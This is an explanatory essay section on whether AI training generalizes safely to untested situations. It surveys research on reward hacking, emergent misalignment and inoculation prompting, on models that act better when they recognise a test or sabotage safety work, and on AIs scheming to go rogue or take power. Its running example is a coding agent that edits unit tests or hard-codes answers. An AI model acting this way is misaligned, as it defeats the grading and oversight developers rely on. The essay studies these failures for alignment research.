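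The most extensive test of held-out behavior is in Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents look for training methods against ten known failures, including deception, reward hacking and compliance with jailbreaks. Each agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, proposed a method, trained a small open model with it for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. For each benchmark, the score was the fraction of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

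closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The agents had to raise the geometric mean of the fraction of the gap they closed on three to five benchmarks for the same failure. A method that closed 40 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 27 percent. Agents therefore could not score well by mastering one benchmark and neglecting the others. A separate check rejected methods that significantly harmed the model's general abilities.

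For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also mostly carried over to conversations of up to five turns in which an auditing program called Petri tried to provoke the failure. Training against only one benchmark did not generalize, just as training close to the blackmail test had not.

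These results show that good behavior can spread to new forms of a known failure, but they don't show that it spreads to failures nobody had thought to measure. Most of the methods built their training examples from the model's own outputs, and the rules forbade copying from a stronger model, so the small models could evidently already produce the better behavior, and training made it more common. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a coding agent would go through.

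In another trial, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received little of its usual alignment training. After training on about 2,400 examples, the model scored 65 percent on alignment, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. But the agent was trying to raise that score, so this result is weaker evidence about unsampled situations than the results on held-out benchmarks.

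### Models that recognize a test

A model may also do well on a held-out test because it has learned to recognize tests and to behave well when it thinks it is in one. OpenAI acknowledges that this awareness has already affected the results of alignment evaluations in current models.

Suppose a model never takes an exploit when it recognizes a test, but otherwise takes one in 10 percent of the situations that offer one. If it recognizes 20 percent of tests, developers will measure an exploit rate of 8 percent. If further training only teaches it to recognize 90 percent of tests, the measured rate will drop to 1 percent, although the model will take exploits as often as before once in use.

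In a study published in September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly withholding information, and then tested them in scenarios that training had left out. Fewer covert actions there could mean that honesty had spread. The main rival explanation, for this and similar studies, is that the models had become better at noticing tests, and both could be true. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to measure how the behavior changes when they make a model more or less suspicious that it is being tested.

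When Chen and colleagues had their agents treat all ten failures together in larger models, they rejected, as a safeguard, any training method that made the model more aware of being evaluated or more likely to refuse harmless requests. This rules out the crudest version of the problem, provided the researchers can measure that awareness.

The rival explanation applies less well to emergent misalignment. A model that recognized a test and wanted to look good would hide its bad behavior, so the measured rates are more likely too low than too high. Agents also still misbehave despite the newer training. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud, among other failures.

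### Exploits framed as permitted

The copy of GPT-4o that learned to write insecure code for a class was trained on the same code as the misaligned copy, and only the requests differed. Two groups turned this observation into a method called inoculation prompting, in which developers add a request for the bad behavior to the training prompts and leave it out when the model is in use.

Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters, and it learned both habits. If every training prompt also contains the instruction to always speak Spanish, the model learns to use capitals but still answers in English. The instruction already makes the model answer in Spanish during training, so training does little to make Spanish a general habit.

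Telling models during training that they were malicious and evil substantially reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code, reward hacks and unusual tastes. To check that the wording mattered, the researchers also tried describing a model whose code often has subtle errors. This worked too, but a nearly identical placebo that left out the errors did not.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) report the most direct test for exploits. They trained a small Qwen model on programming solutions that hard-coded the answer to a visible test. When the training prompts asked for code that passed only that test, the model later hacked less and solved more problems correctly than when they did not. Instructions unrelated to hacking worked much worse. But the method can be sensitive to small changes in wording. In an experiment on flattery, telling the model to "behave"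 as if the user's solution were correct worked far better than telling it to "respond" as if it were.

The kernel formula suggests two reasons why permission would limit the spread. Suppose training imitates an exploit to which the model already gives probability p. With the loss −ln p, the effect on the model's preference for the exploit in another situation x′ is approximately

Δz(x′) ≈ η · K(x′, x) · (1 − p)

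If permission raises p from 0.1 to 0.9, the last factor falls from 0.9 to 0.1, and the spread is only a ninth as large. Tan and colleagues favor this kind of explanation, in which the instruction makes the examples less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model as a whole. Permission might also lower K, because a prompt that asks for the exploit is less similar to one that doesn't.

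Wichers and colleagues provide evidence for the first reason. In four of their five comparisons, instructions that drew out more of the bad behavior before training tended to protect better against it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, none of the instructions made the small Qwen model hack before training, but they still protected the model. That result is hard to explain by surprise and fits better with the idea that the model learned to connect the exploit with the instruction.

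A habit trained under one instruction may return when a prompt contains something similar. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code while telling it that it was evil. It then behaved well on ordinary questions but gave misaligned answers under harmless instructions, such as to be a truth-seeking AI. The original GPT-4.1 and a copy trained on secure code did not do this. Models trained on the classroom version of insecure code had a similar weakness. When questions mentioned preparing materials for a class, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time, but GPT-4o only 0.3 percent.

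How the training examples are produced affects how much misalignment spreads to new situations. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction to do so in every example. When they later repeated the instruction and asked unrelated questions, 21.6 percent of the answers were misaligned if another model had written the training examples, but 11.6 percent if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, adding written reasoning to the examples lowered the rate further. In reinforcement learning, a model likewise learns from its own attempts and often reasons before acting.

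### Reward hacking in Anthropic's production training

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of models that learned to exploit faulty grading in a realistic reinforcement learning pipeline. Learning these exploits led the models to misbehave well beyond the tasks where exploits had been rewarded. They even sabotaged safety research, though training had not rewarded sabotage.

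They then gave the models safety training based on human feedback, using prompts that resembled ordinary chat. According to Dubiński and colleagues, misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained on some agentic tests. So in the same models, an exploit spread to situations that training had not sampled, while safe behavior failed to spread to other such situations. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites this result to argue that alignment may not carry over from a language model to an agent built from it with tools and memory. It adds that nobody yet knows how large this gap generally is.

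Dubiński and colleagues report that telling the models during training that the exploit was permitted reduced the spread of misalignment by 75 to 90 percent. The tests left out the permission, so they do not show what the models would do if a later prompt resembled the permission. MacDiarmid and colleagues instead added the permission to recorded attempts afterwards and trained a model to imitate them. Misalignment persisted, especially in agentic tests. The permission apparently has to be present when the model makes the attempt, which would fit the better results from examples that a model has written itself.

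Permission didn't change which actions earned reward, so the selection pressure toward the exploit in the sampled tasks could be the same while its effect elsewhere was several times smaller. Neither the coverage argument nor the symmetry argument can explain this difference, because both depend only on which situations and actions training scored.

The Anthropic study is weak evidence that bad lessons spread further than good ones. Reward hacking led to sabotage in agentic tasks, while the effects of safety training did not extend beyond chat. But the models learned the exploit in programming tasks, which are much closer to the agentic tests than chat is. The safety training also came second and had to overcome an existing habit. OpenAI's quick repair of GPT-4o is equally weak evidence that good lessons spread further, because that model was returning to behavior it had learned before.

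The o3-mini runs are a fairer comparison because both began with the same model and used the same kind of tasks. Dishonesty increased under the weak grader and decreased under the strict one, so both lessons spread. The sizes of the two changes still can't be compared directly, because a model that already behaves well 95 percent of the time can improve by only 5 percentage points but can get worse by 95. A good lesson will then look weaker than a bad one even if it is equally strong. A proper test would start from a model that misbehaves about half the time, give matched copies opposite lessons of equal strength, and compare them in situations equally far from training.

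## Widening what training samples, and situations that cannot be sampled

Good and bad lessons from training can both carry over to unsampled situations, but neither does so reliably, so developers may prefer to train directly on the situations they care about. Those situations then fall in the top row of the earlier four-case table, where updates act on them. Whether the updates favor safe behavior or the exploit depends on the grader.

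### Hard tasks under different graders

Suppose our coding agent has trained only on tasks it can usually finish, and its developers now add some that are too hard for it. When it fails, it can admit the failure or edit the tests. It will learn to edit the tests if the grader checks only whether they pass, but it will learn to admit failure if careful reviewers give credit only for honest admissions. Wang and colleagues ran something close to this experiment with o3-mini, using a lax grader in one run and a strict grader in the other.

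Most real graders are somewhere in between. Say the grader catches a fraction c of edits. An edit earns 1 if the grader misses it and −L if the grader catches it, while an honest report of failure earns r. The extra reward for the exploit, which we called D earlier, is then

D = (1 − c) − cL − r

Training favors the report when D is negative, which means

c > (1 − r) / (1 + L)

| Credit for an honest report (r) | Penalty for a caught edit (L) | Share of edits the grader must catch |
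|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no share is enough |
| 0 | 1 | over 50% |
| 0.5 | 0 | over 50% |
| 0.5 | 1 | over 25% |
| 0.5 | 4 | over 10% |

So a grader that misses many edits can still teach honesty if it rewards reports or penalizes the edits it catches. This supports Turner's view that we should judge a reward function by the updates it produces. But if reports earn too much credit and training also penalizes long attempts, the agent may learn to give up on tasks it could have finished.

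A more serious problem is that c differs between exploits. Suppose the grader catches 90 percent of edits to the test file but only 10 percent of programs that hard-code the expected answers. With r = 0.5 and no penalty, an edit earns 0.1 on average, a report 0.5 and a hard-coded answer 0.9. Training will then make edits rarer and hard-coded answers more common, so developers who count only edits will think the agent has become honest.

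### When to add tasks and when to leave them out

The advice to "keep exploits out of training" conflicts with the advice to "train on everything that matters" whenever a situation matters and the developers don't fully trust their grader. A rough calculation shows when each is better. Let w be the probability that the grader favors the exploit on some class of tasks, and suppose that long training on those tasks would make the exploit nearly universal there if the grader favors it and nearly eliminate it otherwise. The expected exploit rate is then about w if the developers include the tasks, and g, the rate in unsampled situations, if they leave them out. They should include the tasks if w is smaller than g.

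If the agent edits tests in 30 percent of such tasks and the developers think there is a 2 percent chance that their grader rewards this, they should train on the tasks. They should leave the tasks out if the agent edits tests in only 1 percent of them and the chance that the grader rewards it is 10 percent. They can estimate g, the rate at which the agent edits tests, by running it on a few hundred of the tasks without updating it, so that grading errors can't affect its behavior. Later training on other tasks can change g, so the estimate may become outdated.

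The rule also does not account for effects on other tasks. Rewarding an exploit in one task can lead to deception or sabotage in others, though training on a well-graded task can also improve behavior elsewhere. If developers fear that harm more than they value the improvement, they should require w to be well below g.

Leaving tasks out therefore makes most sense when the agent already behaves well on them, when they rarely come up in use, or when nobody can grade them. To leave tasks out, developers must also be able to recognize them, and a hard task that tempts the agent to cheat may look like an ordinary one. Adding tasks is better when they are common in use, the grading is good, and the agent behaves badly on them without training. This seems to have been the case for Claude 4, whose alignment training was almost entirely chat.

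Sometimes developers can follow both pieces of advice, one after the other. They could first make the test files read-only and show the agent examples of honest reports on impossible tasks. Once the agent makes such reports fairly often, they could add hard tasks with writable tests and careful reviewers. The reviewers would then have plenty of honest reports to reward, instead of waiting for a rare one.

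### Searching for failures

Ordinary sampling is a slow way to find rare failures. Suppose the agent edits tests whenever a project's documentation is in Latin, and one task in a million involves such a project. A run with 100,000 ordinary tasks will probably include none. But if someone discovers the pattern, the developers can write a hundred projects with Latin documentation and train on them. This is an example of adversarial training.

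*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes how Redwood Research tried this on a simple task. One model suggested ways to continue a text, and a classifier filtered out continuations in which somebody got injured. The team built a tool that helped people find injuries the classifier had missed, so that they could train the classifier on those failures. This task was easier than making a coding agent safe, for two reasons. People easily recognize an injury, while a coding agent's exploits can be hard to spot. A filter can also always be made safer by rejecting more text, but a coding agent that rejects every doubtful task is useless.

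*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* follows Paul Christiano in requiring that a model earn high reward on average and also always behave acceptably. It explains that a model can meet the first requirement and still behave terribly on some input that ordinary training is very unlikely to draw. A search for such inputs has to find every kind of failure that will matter in use, and nobody can be sure that it has.

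Fixing the failures can also cause new ones. In a 2025 essay on giving advanced AIs safe motivations, Carlsmith worries about a "whack-a-mole" dynamic, in which training against bad behavior on some inputs keeps producing it on others. He thinks a thorough search would at least reveal this.

Formal verification, which DeepMind (2019) lists alongside adversarial testing, means proving mathematically that a model has some property on every input in a given set. This would make the search unnecessary, but the developers first have to define the property precisely. Precisely defining a property such as "never exploits the tests" comes close to the robust grading that Turner considers unattainable.

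### Correcting errors during use

Developers can also keep training a model while people use it. Once a new kind of situation has come up a few times and someone has graded the results, it is no longer unsampled. Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* isolates the case in which this should be enough, where only a large number of the AI's decisions together can do serious damage. Developers then don't have to predict how the model will generalize, because they can correct its errors as they sample them. Christiano wanted to separate out an easier part of the alignment problem, and real systems may not meet the condition.

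The cost of learning this way is easy to estimate. Suppose a new kind of faulty project appears and the agent edits the tests every time. Reviewers check 1 percent of its finished tasks, and correcting the habit takes 50 graded failures. By then, the agent will have edited tests about 5,000 times. If each edit costs a user ten minutes, users will have lost around 830 hours in total. In general, each new kind of situation costs about

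m · C / a

where m is the number of graded failures needed, a is the fraction of tasks that reviewers check, and C is the cost of one failure. The low-stakes condition means that this total is tolerable, even after adding up all the new situations that will come along. If C is a catastrophe, the total is intolerable even if reviewers check every task and one failure is enough to correct the model.

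Ziegler and colleagues were interested in this second case. They distinguish a low-stakes regime, in which good average performance is enough, from a high-stakes regime, in which a model must avoid the worst failures. An edited test is low-stakes in a hobby project but might be high-stakes in the control software of a medical device.

Training depends on good grading even when the stakes are low. In a 2022 AXRP podcast interview, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler credits Christiano with dividing the alignment problem into overseeing AI systems well and preventing catastrophes. Continued training helps with oversight only if reviewers can recognize errors. If they mistake hard-coded answers for good work, more training makes such answers more common. Training also can't correct behavior in situations that the agent has learned to avoid.

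Christiano himself points out that low stakes don't guarantee safety. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. In that world, no single decision by an AI could cause a disaster, but things can still get steadily worse if people don't understand what the AI is doing.

### What 10,000 clean tests establish

When errors are too costly to correct during use, developers have to rely more on tests beforehand. Suppose they test the agent on 10,000 independent tasks and find no failures. If the true failure rate is x, the chance of such a clean result is

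(1 − x)^10,000

This falls to 5 percent when x is about 0.03 percent. So the developers can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.03 percent, which still allows up to 300 failures in a million uses. In the earlier example with 300,000 high-stakes situations, the agent needed a failure rate of about one in six million. Establishing that rate by testing alone would take around 18 million tests without a failure.

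The bound also applies only to situations drawn in the same way as the tests. If large Rust projects make up 5 percent of real tasks but none of the tests, the agent might fail in every one of them, so the upper bound on its failure rate across all tasks rises from 0.03 to about 5.03 percent. More tests of the same kind can reduce only the 0.03. If the model recognizes tests and behaves better in them, the measured failure rate may be too low even when the tests are exact copies of real tasks.

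If developers train on the failures they find and then run the same tests again, a clean result may mean only that the agent has learned those particular cases, so the calculation needs new tests. Adversarial searches can't replace these tests, because they find failures without measuring how common those failures are. They are still useful when failures are so rare that 10,000 random tests would probably miss them.

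### Dangerous inputs

Some situations are too dangerous to test. Carlsmith calls an input dangerous if it gives the AI a real option to go rogue, such as by escaping from its developers or seizing power, with a non-trivial chance of success. Developers can retrain an AI after it fails on a safe input, but not after it takes over the world. What the AI learns from safe inputs must therefore lead it to reject every such option, a challenge he calls "generalization without room for mistakes".

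Danger doesn't always depend on anything the AI can see. Carlsmith mentions a lab that closely oversees only some of a set of tasks that otherwise look the same. The overseen tasks are safe because oversight blocks rogue actions, while the others are dangerous. If the AI can't tell the two groups apart, its policy gives every action the same probability in both, so training on the overseen tasks changes its behavior on the others in the same way. The hard cases are dangerous inputs that an AI can distinguish from safe ones, perhaps because it has access it never had before.

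Carlsmith thinks the challenge might not be so difficult by itself, but he describes five problems that make it harder. One is that developers may misjudge behavior even on safe inputs. In a talk based on the essay, his example is an AI that tampers with unit tests and earns reward because the reward function fails to detect the tampering. He adds that cheating on tests is not the same as taking over the world, and that it is an open question which flaws in grading lead to which kinds of dangerous behavior.

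Developers may also fail to fix a problem even when they can see exactly what is wrong on safe inputs. For example, today's models remain vulnerable to jailbreaks, although they are capable of refusing and developers can tell when they don't.

Other inputs would be safe to test, but developers can't obtain them. Carlsmith's examples include a world in which someone has cured cancer, and the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. An AI could instantly check the factors and take them as a sign that the world had changed. Developers can get only a small number of tasks that take months. Safe inputs also become scarcer as AIs become more capable, because even ordinary conversation may be dangerous with an AI that is extremely good at manipulating people.

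Carlsmith worries most that an AI might deliberately undermine its developers' efforts. Normally they could train it on one kind of safe input, check that its good behavior carries over to a second kind, and infer that it will carry over to dangerous inputs too. This inference is much weaker if the AI wants access to dangerous inputs and knows that good behavior will help it get that access. The last problem is that developers understand little of what goes on inside current models, and better understanding would help with all the other problems.

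Carlsmith has also argued that training on a wider range of inputs narrows the set of motivations that fit the data, as long as the grading is accurate. The same is true of the policies in our table of eight situations. Four policies fit the original six situations, and also grading one of the two large Rust situations would leave two. If k situations are unsampled and d of them are dangerous, sampling all the safe ones reduces the number of fitting policies from 2ᵏ to 2ᵈ. With k = 30 and d = 10, the number falls from over a billion to 1,024, but only one of those policies behaves safely in all ten dangerous situations.

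These numbers are not probabilities, as we saw with counting arguments. More importantly, wide training limits the kinds of bad policy that can survive it. An agent that has reported faulty tests in every language and every size of project can't be following the rule "report faults in small projects". If it still goes wrong on dangerous inputs, something that distinguishes them from safe ones must cause the failure. This would be true of a schemer, and also of an agent without any plan whose good behavior fails when it first has real power.

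Developers could try to test for both by giving an AI a fake opportunity to go rogue. Carlsmith doubts they can rely on this, because an AI smarter than the developers will probably recognize the fake. Even perfect fakes can fail if they are too expensive to make in large numbers. Suppose the developers can make only 20, and the AI will later have 1,000 real opportunities. An AI that goes rogue in a random 1 percent of cases has an 82 percent chance of passing all 20 tests, but it is almost certain to go rogue at least once in the 1,000 real cases.

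### A friend with a gun

Carlsmith nevertheless sees some grounds for hope. He is confident that his friend Bob wouldn't kill him if given the chance, although Bob has never had one. In the talk, he imagines handing Bob a gun. He also notes that engineers got the moon landing right on the first attempt that really mattered, after many tests of other kinds.

Both examples show that people can sometimes predict behavior in a situation they have never sampled, so safe generalization is at least possible. But Carlsmith's trust in Bob rests partly on the behavior of other people, many of whom have had access to guns. We have no such record of powerful AIs with an opportunity to take over. Carlsmith also acknowledges that Bob has an incentive to stay out of prison. The moon landing was difficult, but the engineers understood the physics and did not have to worry about the rocket deceiving them.

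In Carlsmith's more detailed example, an AI has never met a fan of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. Throughout its training, it could press a button that would give it more computing power and help with almost any task, but its developers have trained it not to. To predict whether it will press the button when it first talks to a Dolphins fan, the developers can leave fans of three other teams out of training and see what the AI does when it meets them. If it doesn't press the button with any of them, and isn't trying to mislead anyone, we have good reason to expect the same with Dolphins fans.

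This is a sound way to test generalization. For the coding agent, developers could leave one programming language at a time out of training and check whether the agent still reports faulty tests. But as Carlsmith says, a move from safe to dangerous inputs may be unlike any change that developers can study safely. Dolphins fans, for example, don't give the AI the new power that makes an input dangerous.

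He also points out that an AI doesn't have to be safe on every imaginable dangerous input, only on those it will actually meet. Turner argues similarly about reward functions when he rejects guarantees over all conceivable plans. Developers can reduce the number of dangerous inputs by restricting what the AI has access to, but they can keep fewer restrictions as the work they want from it becomes more important.

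Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that an AI can be safe even if its motives are considerably flawed. An image classifier can be reliable enough to use even though it makes strange mistakes on some images that no person would get wrong. Similarly, an AI with odd motives could be safe if those motives lead it to reject the options to go rogue that it encounters. An AI that will reshape the whole future according to its own values would need much better values than one that only has to follow instructions and refuse to go rogue.

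He admits that this doesn't address every concern. An AI strongly motivated to reach some goal may look for the nearest route that its prohibitions don't cover. A coding agent that has learned never to edit a test file might instead change the program that runs the tests. Strange motives also make an AI's behavior in new situations harder to predict. So the argument lowers the standard that generalization has to meet, but doesn't show that training will meet it.

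### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

If developers can't teach a model the right action for every situation, they might teach it to notice when it doesn't know what to do. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut proposes that a model should detect unfamiliar situations and then act cautiously, for example by asking a person for help. His example is a robot that has learned to make coffee on an uncluttered surface and one day finds a vase in the way. Even a perfect learner couldn't tell from the robot's training data whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral.

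Plaut thinks training cannot cover every such case, partly because the world keeps changing. Constant human supervision would be too slow and take too many people. If the model signals for supervision only when needed, one person can supervise many models. While it waits, the model can do nothing or follow some other safe routine.

Plaut and his colleagues tested the idea in CoinRun, the game in which agents learned to run to the end of the level instead of going to the coin. At each step, the agent could carry on or hand over to a mentor, who played the rest of the level. The researchers compared several rules for when to ask for help, including a baseline in which the agent decided at random at the start of each level. The more sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did not beat this baseline. Plaut suspects that they are poorly suited to a change as subtle as moving a small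 yellow coin.

Two simple rules worked best. Under one, the agent asked when the probability of its most likely action fell below a threshold. Under the other, it asked with a small fixed probability at every step. The second rule doesn't depend on the situation, but it makes the agent more likely to ask in longer levels. If the probability were 1 percent per step, the agent would ask in about 39 percent of levels that last 50 steps and 99 percent of levels that last 500. Plaut notes that this works only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. A coding agent can edit a test within a few steps, long before such a rule is likely to make it ask.

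He reports better results from a simple change to language-model agents' instructions. The researchers told the agents that they could quit, and should if they couldn't rule out harmful consequences. Safety rose by 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. The agents evidently had some ability to recognize risky situations but didn't use it by default.

Caution also has to generalize, because deciding whether to ask for help in an unsampled situation is behavior that training did not sample. If our agent trained only on familiar projects, where it never needed to ask, the symmetry argument applies to its caution as well as its honesty.

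Caution may still be easier to generalize than correct behavior. The robot doesn't need to know what the vase is worth, only that it has never dealt with one. Developers can train the agent on many kinds of unfamiliar situations, reward it for asking for help, and test it on kinds they left out. They can also have a separate program detect unfamiliar situations, so that less depends on the agent's judgment. But the CoinRun results show that such a detector can miss the change that matters.

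Suppose 1 percent of tasks are unfamiliar, and a detector recognizes 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. If the agent asks for help whenever a task is flagged, it will ask in nearly 6 percent of all tasks, and only about 15 percent of its requests will involve unfamiliar ones. Busy users may start to approve requests without reading them. In every million tasks, the agent will still act alone in 1,000 unfamiliar ones. If the detector misses mainly the tasks in which the agent would take an exploit, asking for help will prevent few exploits.

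Plaut concedes that a misaligned model would probably misreport its uncertainty to avoid asking. He intends his method as part of training, not as a monitor for finished models. He would design the model to be uncertain about its own objective, so that it has a reason to ask. For this to work, the model must still be uncertain when it first meets a dangerous input. It may also fail to recognize that the input is unfamiliar. If a coding agent finds a password that gives it control of its developers' servers, the files and commands may look like those in thousands of earlier tasks, and a detector of unfamiliar inputs may not flag them.
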